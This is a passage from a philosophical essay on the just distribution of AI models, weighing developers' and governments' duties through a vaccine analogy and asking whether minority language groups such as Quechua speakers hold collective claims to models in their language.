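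Price is one barrier to access. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, a blog analysis, judges ChatGPT's price by a United Nations benchmark for broadband, which counts as affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of average national income per person. A US$20 monthly subscription costs US$240 a year, so it meets the benchmark only where average income is at least US$12,000. The measure is crude because it leaves out free versions, and average income is a weak guide to what poor people in rich countries can afford.

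Sharp and colleagues describe a possible remedy called "universal basic agency", which would guarantee every citizen an agent good enough to be useful. Agents would count as what Rawls called primary goods, things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Some people could still have more or better agents. A government could run its own service or subsidise private ones, but relying on a single provider could lock it in and weaken competition.

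A guaranteed minimum level of access works well when one person's gain isn't another's loss. If an agent helps a widow claim a pension she is entitled to, it doesn't matter to her that a banker has a better agent, but it matters a lot if the two agents are negotiating her rent with each other. Sharp and colleagues regard this direct competition between agents as one way the new inequality differs from earlier ones. A fixed minimum would become less valuable to the widow whenever landlords upgraded their agents. A rule limiting what landlords' agents may do might protect her better.

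The guarantee also covers citizens, which leaves open what a country should do if it can't afford to provide this access. It could buy agents from abroad, but Sharp and colleagues warn that governments might allow exports of only weaker versions. The country's citizens might then have the promised minimum and still lose every negotiation with a foreign company.

### Who owes the access

Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues argued that drug companies had special duties in the pandemic because nobody else could make the vaccines. They added that being able to help doesn't by itself determine how much a company must do. Under one of the arrangements they considered acceptable, a company could sell directly to governments but had to reserve a share for the countries in greatest need from the start. If the poorest countries needed 30 per cent of the doses to reduce deaths, the company could sell at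 most 70 per cent directly to other countries. It would also publish its contracts.

An AI developer that releases a model capable of hacking hospitals creates part of the danger, so in that respect it has a stronger duty than vaccine makers, who didn't create the virus. The developer can reply that the security flaws already existed and that a rival will soon release a similar model. Both points reduce its responsibility but don't remove it.

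The developer also controls some of the scarcity, because it chooses the release date. If the 100 units are one month's supply from its computers, delaying the release by a month would provide 100 more, enough to repair all 1,000 hospitals. The public would get the model later, and a thief or a rival might make the wait pointless, but the developer would still be partly responsible for the shortage before release.

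The developer's home state has a duty to its own residents, and the vaccine debate produced several views of how far that duty goes. *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* argued that governments have both a right and a duty to secure vaccine for their citizens first, as long as they also properly fund a fair global supply. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) argued that a government could keep the doses it needed to bring deaths down to the level of a bad flu season, but then had to do its part to share. It also argued that having developed the vaccine, or paid for the research through taxes, gave a government no right to keep more.

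Suppose the developer is based in Bena. If Bena's government puts its own hospitals first without limit, it uses all 100 units to repair 500 of its 600 hospitals, and the other states get nothing. If Bena's risk instead falls to an ordinary level once 400 are safe, the flu-season standard lets it keep 80 units and requires it to release 20. Dividing those by exposed hospitals gives Alta 5 and Cora 15, enough to repair a quarter of the hospitals in each. The figure of 400 is invented. There is no agreed measure of ordinary risk from hacking to compare with a bad flu season, so a home state can always say that it isn't safe yet.

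Alta's government owes its patients what nobody else can easily provide, such as technicians to install the repairs and honest figures on which hospitals need them. It also has to use the access for hospitals. Emanuel and colleagues thought that outsiders should rarely withhold vaccines to make a government distribute them fairly, because this would hurt the people they meant to help. They made an exception for extreme cases, such as a government hoarding doses for a ruling elite.

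With software, outsiders can do better than withhold help. If Alta's government hands its 10 units to its spies, the developer can stop dealing with the government, search the hospitals' software for flaws itself and send the repairs to the manufacturers. Alta's patients would still get what they have a claim to, and the government would have no claim of its own to the units if it was only a channel for helping patients.

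## Whether equal respect for persons gives groups claims of their own

When a developer bypasses Alta's government and sends repairs straight to the hospitals, nobody with a claim loses anything, because only the patients had one. Bypassing a people is harder to defend when the good is a language. A company could serve every speaker of Quechua without ever consulting the Quechua, and some defenders of minority cultures would say that it still owed them something as a people. They needn't deny that individuals matter most, because their argument begins with individuals:

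1. Everyone has an equal claim to respect.
2. A dominant AI model built around one group's language and values lowers the standing of everyone else.
3. Language and culture are goods that people can have only together.
4. So whoever has to put this right owes the remedy to the group, and not only to its members one by one.

The steps come from different writers, most of whom were writing long before language models existed.

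### What equal respect asks for

Hardly anyone rejects equal respect for persons, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor describes two kinds of politics that both appeal to equal respect. One gives all citizens the same rights and ignores their differences. Supporters of the other want society to acknowledge what is distinctive about a person or a people, and they object that supposedly neutral rules reflect the majority's culture.

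Taylor calls recognition "a vital human need" because he thinks people work out who they are in conversation with others. If their society keeps showing them a demeaning picture of themselves, they may come to believe it, as he says many colonised peoples did. On this view, a student who finds every day that the most capable AI she has used handles her grandmother's Quechua badly might decide that the language is only useful at home.

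That is plausible, but it is a claim about her psychology, and Taylor allows that people may have exaggerated the effect. The experiments that compared models with national surveys measured how closely the models' answers matched the survey responses. They did not test whether a poor match changed how people saw themselves.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, offer a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's self-image. They borrow the standard of "parity of participation" from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. A society meets it when its adult members can deal with one another as peers. This requires that they have enough resources and that no entrenched norms mark some of them as lesser. Fraser illustrates the difference between the two conditions with a black Wall Street banker, who has the resources but can't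 get a taxi to stop for him.

Suppose a clinic in Cochabamba puts an AI assistant on its appointments line. A Spanish speaker gets an appointment for Thursday, while a Quechua speaker gets a garbled question about her date of birth and hangs up. She now has lower standing in the society they share, whatever either of them thinks of Quechua. But if an image model puts the wrong hat on a Quechua dancer, that may not lower anyone's standing. Engelmann and Susser hold that an inaccurate picture is unjust only if it helps keep people in a subordinate position, and that an accurate one can do this too. They cite image searches that returned mostly men for "doctors" and mostly women for "nurses", which roughly matched the staff of American hospitals.

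The student in Bolivia isn't a fellow citizen of the developers in California, so she can't easily appeal to what citizens owe one another. But she can make that appeal to the clinic and her own government, because they brought the model into dealings between Bolivians. The claim about standing therefore holds only for some uses of a model.

Equal respect also doesn't entitle a people to praise. Taylor thinks it makes sense to ask outsiders to start by presuming that a long-established culture has something to teach them, but not to demand a favourable verdict as a right, since a compulsory verdict isn't a judgement. A ministry can fairly complain if a model lacks information about the country's poets, but not if it doesn't rank them equal to Tolstoy.

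### Equal treatment and unequal burdens

The British political philosopher Brian Barry would have rejected much of this. In *Culture and Equality* (2001) he argues that treating people equally means giving them the same rules and the same options. Because every rule burdens some people more than others, he doesn't think an uneven burden makes a rule unfair. Britain, for example, exempts Sikhs who wear turbans from its motorcycle-helmet law. Barry thinks that if the case for helmets is strong enough to bind everyone else, it should normally bind Sikhs too, and that if the case is weaker than that, the government should drop the law. He also refuses to treat beliefs like disabilities, because a woman whose religion forbids driving, unlike a blind woman, is able to drive and chooses not to.

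This is hard to answer where values are concerned. A devout user who finds a chatbot too relaxed about divorce gets the same product as an atheist, and she can tell it what she believes or ignore it. To show that someone has wronged her, she must point to more than a bad fit, such as a public office requiring her to use that chatbot.

But Barry makes an exception for language. A state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools and offices in some language, and its choice favours people who grew up speaking it. He adds that languages are conventions that can be learnt, which suggests that Bolivia could teach the student good Spanish. She would still spend years learning what her classmate picked up from his parents, and Barry's principle of equal treatment doesn't explain why she should have to do all the extra work.

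### Culture as a context of choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks this cost is unfair. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he extends Dworkin's shipwreck example by imagining that two ships reach the island, one large and one small. The passengers bid for its resources with equal means before discovering that the two groups have different cultures. The people from the small ship end up with plots scattered among the majority's, and have to work and go to court in a foreign language. To live in their own culture, they must give up resources that the majority can spend on anything they like. They didn't choose to be a minority, so Kymlicka thinks equality requires some compensation, as it does for other unchosen disadvantages.

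Language models create the same kind of disadvantage. Suppose it costs US$900,000 to make a model fluent in a language, however many people speak it. Nine million speakers could cover that with 10 cents each, but 100,000 speakers would have to pay US$9 each.

Kymlicka values culture for what it does for individuals. People choose how to live from the options their society offers, and they understand those options through its language and stories. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he concludes that freedom depends on access to a "societal culture", which includes schools, workplaces and media as well as customs. Kymlicka (2016) described his aim as a plausible account of how individual autonomy relies on "a cultural context of choice". He gives the strongest claims to Indigenous peoples and to nations such as the Catalans, and weaker ones to immigrants, most of whom chose to move. Māori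 would therefore have much stronger claims than Wellington's Cantonese families, although the grandchildren in those families did not choose to move.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that anyone needs one culture in particular. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie. Waldron's cosmopolitan lives in San Francisco, has Irish ancestors, eats Chinese food and listens to Verdi sung by a Māori soprano on Japanese equipment. Such a person needs cultural materials to choose from, but those materials can come from anywhere. Waldron also warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them can involve old hatreds as well as old traditions.

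Kymlicka replies that an American who eats Chinese food and reads her child Grimm's fairy tales hasn't joined three cultures, because she is enjoying, in English, what her English-speaking society has absorbed. This seems right about language, since even Waldron's cosmopolitan needs to know one language well enough to handle a dispute with a landlord.

The argument is much less convincing when applied to values. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* points out that people can fully assess their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. A model that wrote beautiful Quechua but expressed only traditional Andean opinions would therefore narrow the context of choice it was built to support. Kymlicka's argument supports a model that can explain Buddhism, Marxism and Norwegian family customs in Quechua.

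### Parity of esteem

Minority rights may be defensible without the argument from autonomy. *Regrouping in Defence of Minority Rights* casts doubt on Kymlicka's reasoning but holds that there are other ways to defend these rights. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs develops one of the most detailed defences for languages in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011).

Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English, because a common language lets ordinary people in different countries talk and organise. But he sees an injustice when speakers of two languages meet and the same side always has to switch. He compares it to a society in which people of one caste always bow to people of another. Even if bowing were no burden, they would still have a complaint. By the same reasoning, a student who gives up on Quechua and retypes her question in Spanish defers in a small way, and she does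 so several times a day while her Spanish-speaking classmates never do.

Van Parijs's remedy is to give each language a territory where it comes first in schools and public offices, and where newcomers are expected to learn it. Estonia's school app fits this well, but a pupil from a Russian-speaking family is then the one who has to adapt. He can correctly answer that Russian comes first elsewhere, but that won't help her in class. Treating languages equally doesn't mean treating their speakers equally, so a scheme that gave every language equal support would have the same fault as one that gave every state equal access.

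Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, argues in *Equal Recognition* (2014) that a state which supports the majority's language and culture owes minorities comparable support, in proportion to their numbers, but doesn't owe them success. A state can treat a language fairly even if its speakers gradually stop using it. Patten's earlier paper *Cultural Success* explains why people confuse fair treatment with success. Anyone attached to a culture wants it to flourish, so it seems natural to think that cultural rights exist to make it flourish.

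Equal support per head may leave speakers of a small language with nothing usable. If a government spent US$1 per person on language models, the larger group in the earlier example would get US$9 million and the smaller one US$100,000, a ninth of what its model costs. The government would have to spend more per person on the minority or choose a cheaper option, such as fine-tuning the majority's model. Kymlicka's shipwreck example gives a reason to spend more, but no way to work out how much more.

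Van Parijs and Patten are concerned mainly with states, and a company has no official language to choose. Their arguments apply to a developer mostly when a government puts its model into schools and offices, and in that case the speakers' complaint is primarily against the government.

### From a shared good to a group's claim

Even if Quechua speakers have a good claim to a model that works in Quechua, it takes a further argument to show that the claim belongs to the Quechua as a group. The usual argument is that a language has to be shared with other speakers.

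The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes a well-known argument by the Canadian legal philosopher Denise Réaume that only groups can have rights to what she calls "participatory goods". These are goods, such as a friendship or a team game, that are worth having only if others enjoy them too. Réaume counts aspects of a shared language among them. Individuals can have a right to clean air, by contrast, because it is good for each person who breathes it, whether or not it benefits anyone else.

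A language may well be a participatory good, but a language model is much more like clean air, because the student can use a Quechua model alone and it is no worse for her if nobody else does. Thousands of people may have supplied the text it was trained on, but Réaume's test concerns how people enjoy a good, so making it together isn't enough. The argument therefore goes wrong when it moves from the language to the model.

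A defender can repair this by saying that the model matters for its effect on the language. If teenagers do their homework, flirt and look for jobs in Spanish because their assistants work better in Spanish, Quechua loses some of the conversations that keep it alive, and every speaker is worse off. The right is then to the language, and the model is a means of protecting it. This is reasonable, but the claim now depends on evidence that a good model would keep people speaking Quechua. On Réaume's view, such rights hold only against outsiders, so the claim also gives the group no power over its own members.

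Even a right to the language needn't belong to anything beyond its speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "corporate" rights, which belong to a group as a single entity, from "collective" rights, which belong to its members jointly. Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, gave the standard account of collective rights. People have one when their shared interest in a public good justifies placing a duty on someone, although no single member's interest would be enough. For example, the safety of all a city's pedestrians might oblige it to build a network of walkways, even though one pedestrian's safety couldn't.

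The speakers of the small language pass this test on modest assumptions. If a model would be worth US$20 to each of the 100,000 speakers, together they would gain US$2 million. No speaker can demand that the government spend US$900,000 to give her a US$20 benefit, but the speakers together have a claim that none of them has alone. That claim lapses if they stop needing the model, so it is derivative, though it derives from interests that are too small to count as claims until they are added together.

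Adding up individual members' interests puts the smallest groups at a disadvantage. By the same sum, a dozen speakers of Makah would gain US$240 in total. *Group rights and shared interests* also observes that this approach treats nations and stamp collectors alike, as individuals who share an interest. People who feel that a nation is different in kind from a hobby will want a corporate right. Miodrag Jovanović, a Serbian legal theorist, grounds such a right in the idea that national, linguistic and religious groups can have value apart from what they do for their members.

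Some theories of rights make a corporate claim harder to establish for the groups that need it. If only beings that can make choices can have rights, a group needs some way of making decisions. Bolivia could qualify because it has a parliament, and so could Anthropic, but Quechua speakers could not, because they are spread over several countries and have no common institutions.

### The survival of a culture

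Taylor gives the best example of a group aim that the interests of living members don't explain. When he was writing, Quebec barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, and required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French. A liberal could defend some of this as keeping French available as a resource, like a park. But Quebec also wanted to ensure that people would use French in the future. Taylor says its policies "actively seek to create members". He thinks Kymlicka's argument can't justify that, because it protects people who now live in a culture under pressure, not the survival of the culture through indefinite generations.

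He is probably right about Kymlicka. But the group's claim may extend no further than the argument for it. Suppose the grandchildren of today's Quechua speakers grow up happily in Spanish, without anyone having pushed their families into it. They have missed something, but it is hard to say who wronged them. (Where a state pushed families to give up their language, as with te reo Māori, the case is one for redress.) The grandparents may be heartbroken, and that counts, though what they want concerns how other people live.

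*Multiculturalism* (1994), an expanded edition of Taylor's essay, includes a reply by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argues that a state can't preserve cultures the way conservationists preserve species. In his view, a culture survives because its members know the alternatives and still choose it, so a state could guarantee its survival only by taking away their freedom to reject it.

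Taylor thinks a society can pursue a common goal and remain liberal if it respects people who don't share the goal and never restricts basic liberties such as free speech and due process. He doesn't count choosing the language of a shop sign among those liberties. If he is right, Quebec may use its own taxes to buy a French-first assistant for its schools, but that permission doesn't oblige a company in San Francisco to provide one. To argue that the company has such an obligation, a defender has to point to something it did, such as taking the text without asking or promising to serve everybody.

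### A say in the model

Quechua speakers might be content with an excellent model even though they had no say in how a foreign company made it, including how it spells their language. Peru's education ministry writes Quechua with three vowels, while a language academy in Cusco insists on five. A model that millions of people use could settle this old dispute in a few years by always spelling the same way.

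No individual Quechua speaker has a right to settle how a widely used model spells the language, because that would give her power over all the other speakers. The encyclopedia's entry makes the same point about self-determination. If one citizen alone had a right to his nation's self-government, he would have a right over his compatriots' lives that they lacked. So if anyone has a right to a say in the spelling, the speakers have it together. They can have this right even if they like the spelling the model uses, just as people under a kind colonial governor still lack self-government.

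This is somewhat more than a claim to good service. It is still a collective right that the speakers hold jointly, and it covers only matters that have to be the same for everyone. The company could greatly narrow it by letting each user pick a spelling.

### Members who lose

If a group gets a say, someone has to speak for it. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that group rights often give the group's men more power. The people who negotiate for a culture tend to be older men, and many of the customs they defend concern marriage and the home. In the 1980s France quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. When reporters eventually asked the wives about polygamy, the women described it as barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France.

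Such disputes are common. *Cultural Dissent* mentions Pueblo Indians who denounce their tribal leaders' rules as sexist and Catholics who dissent over contraception. It also suggests that societies are becoming more like one another and more varied internally.

Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a minority from the majority's decisions, from internal restrictions, which limit what the minority's own members may do. He argues that liberals can accept many of the protections but should reject the restrictions. Okin thought this distinction missed most of the problem, because girls are taught a subordinate role at home, where there is no formal rule to object to.

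A model tuned to a community's values fits the distinction between external protections and internal restrictions especially badly. It looks like an external protection because it replaces foreign opinions, but its users are members of the community. If its advice to a fifteen-year-old girl is that her brother's schooling comes first, that advice doesn't forbid her anything, so a court would find no restriction to strike down.

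Engelmann and Susser take from Fraser a test that does catch this. A group has to show that prevailing norms deny its members equal standing, and that the recognition it wants won't lower some members' standing relative to others. A minority religion fails if it seeks recognition for practices that undermine women's equality. A request for good grammar and knowledge of local courts passes easily. A request for a package of national values passes only if it doesn't lower the standing of women and dissenters, which is hard to establish without consulting them.

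Several critics objected that Okin treated women in minority cultures as victims with no minds of their own, when some of them value the customs she wanted to end. That is a fair complaint about her tone, but it doesn't count against her practical proposal that the women, especially the younger ones, must take part in any negotiation. They may turn out to want the custom, the model or neither.

### A model that adapts to each user

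Adapting the assistant to each user is a rival remedy that needs no negotiation with groups. The student could tell her assistant, or it could learn, that she writes Quechua, goes to a Pentecostal church, studies engineering and thinks her uncle can wait for his money. Everyone would get the same adaptable product, as Barry would want, and a user with four cultural sources could draw on all four. Okin's fifteen-year-old could choose settings that her father dislikes. Since a person's country is only a weak guide to her values, asking her should also work better than asking her government.

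However, individual settings can't adapt a personal assistant to a language it was never trained on. Somebody has to gather text and speech from thousands of people and agree on terms with them, as Te Hiku did.

Group categories may also return without users being told. Engelmann and Susser point out that models personalise their answers partly by inferring which social groups a user belongs to. A student who types in Quechua from a village could get advice meant for a pious farmer. Asking her directly would be better than guessing, but few people will fill in a long questionnaire before their first question, and many never change a setting. The developer therefore has to choose a default, and most users will stay close to it.

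Public services limit personal settings too, since a tax office or a school needs some defaults that are the same for everyone.

People whose assistants suit them perfectly still have to deal with one another. Suppose the student's assistant agrees with her that the money was a gift, while her uncle's agrees with him that it was a debt of honour. Both are served very well, but they are no closer to settling their dispute.

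So some decisions about models have to be collective, but that doesn't show that groups have claims of their own. Every country has to choose which side of the road to drive on, and nobody concludes from this that motorists as a group have moral rights of their own.

### Deciding the defaults fairly

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose approaching such decisions by aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. They reject two familiar targets for AI, that it should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both leave too much open and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system to the people its actions influence, who disagree about what is valuable.

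Gabriel, in a talk on the paper, said that the familiar targets give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. The niece's assistant, for example, is advising her about her uncle's money, though he doesn't use the assistant himself. If it simply helps its user, it will help her against him.

On this account, the system's makers owe a justification to the people it affects. A state or a people has a part in the process insofar as it represents some of those affected. The result could still vary from place to place, because Gabriel and Keeling expect their principles to be sensitive to context. A fair process might well result in an assistant in rural Bolivia that assumes relatives lend to each other on trust. Users there would get much of what a national model is meant to provide, without anyone having to settle whether nations have rights to models.

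A great deal then depends on the process, and here defenders of group claims can make their strongest argument. Giving everyone in the world one vote on a model's defaults would mean that Quechua speakers lose as surely as the passengers from the small ship, while giving every people one vote would make a Quechua speaker count for far more than a Mandarin speaker. Broome's idea of fairness, which *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies to this problem, allows a compromise because it recognizes that claims differ in strength. Quechua speakers have a much stronger claim over how a model writes Quechua than over how it explains gravity, so they could have most of the say on the first question and an ordinary share on the second.

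The methods developers use now don't do this. In training from human feedback, as Engelmann and Susser describe it, people compare pairs of answers and the developer usually combines their judgements into a single score. If 90 people prefer one answer and 10 prefer another, a model that simply maximises the score gives the first answer every time, rather than giving the second a tenth of the time. Recruiting more varied judges changes who is in the 90, but the developer still averages their judgements.

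Schuster and Kilov (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of three leading methods (crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions) gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

Any fairer process would probably need group representatives, since 100,000 speakers can't all attend a meeting. That is a good practical reason for dealing with groups. The representatives would be delegates whom the speakers could replace, and a delegate who bargained away the interests of the women in the group would have exceeded her authority.

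### Whether equal respect can support priority access

The arguments so far concern models that suit a group. It is much harder for a group to use equal respect to claim a model before others, because not everyone can have priority.

Taylor's essay opens by distinguishing honour from dignity. In hierarchical societies people sought honour, which depends on others going without. The Order of Canada, a national award, would be worthless if the government gave it to every adult Canadian. Modern democracies replaced honour with dignity, which everyone has. A government that wants early access as a mark of its people's standing is asking for honour, so it can't justify the request by appealing to equal dignity.

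Those left out could also make the same argument. If ten of the United Nations' 193 members get a model early, and exclusion lowers a people's standing, then 183 peoples have a complaint. Admitting Portugal on those grounds leaves 182 with the same complaint, and they can now cite Portugal's admission as a precedent. Engelmann and Susser adopt Fraser's rule that a remedy for unequal standing is acceptable only if it doesn't itself create unequal standing. Giving one nation priority on grounds of respect breaks that rule almost by definition.

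Equal respect does give people grounds to object when others get priority. Portuguese users had a strong complaint about the June directive. That complaint supports ending the nationality rule, but it does not support serving Portugal before Brazil.

Equality between governments would at most justify giving each of them the same terms. A government might answer that this is all it wants, and that its citizens feel like second-class people when their ministers have to ask Washington for a model. That feeling is understandable, but equal shares per state would be unfair to people in large states, who would each get less. Equality between governments also does nothing for peoples who don't have a government.

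Equal respect for persons is compatible with two kinds of priority. One is for people in greater danger. If the hospitals whose patients are most at risk get a model first, the others have no reason to feel looked down on, because the same rule would have put them first if their patients had been most at risk. But this rule depends on patients' risk, and would favour the same hospital whatever nation it belonged to.

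The other is a temporary correction. Taylor reports that people often defend reverse discrimination in hiring as a way to make up for a handicap left by past discrimination, which should end when the handicap does. He finds this argument convincing where the facts support it. Hospitals that lost access to a model in June because of their nationality could make a similar argument for early access to the next one. They would have to show that the cutoff left them behind, and their priority would end once they caught up.

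Nationally tuned models mostly avoid the difficulty, because a good Quechua model takes nothing away from people who speak other languages. But Aymara, another of Bolivia's official languages, has fewer speakers than Quechua. If the government pays only for a Quechua model, an Aymara speaker who rings the clinic in Cochabamba will have the same complaint her Quechua-speaking neighbour had before, and the government will already have accepted the argument behind it.
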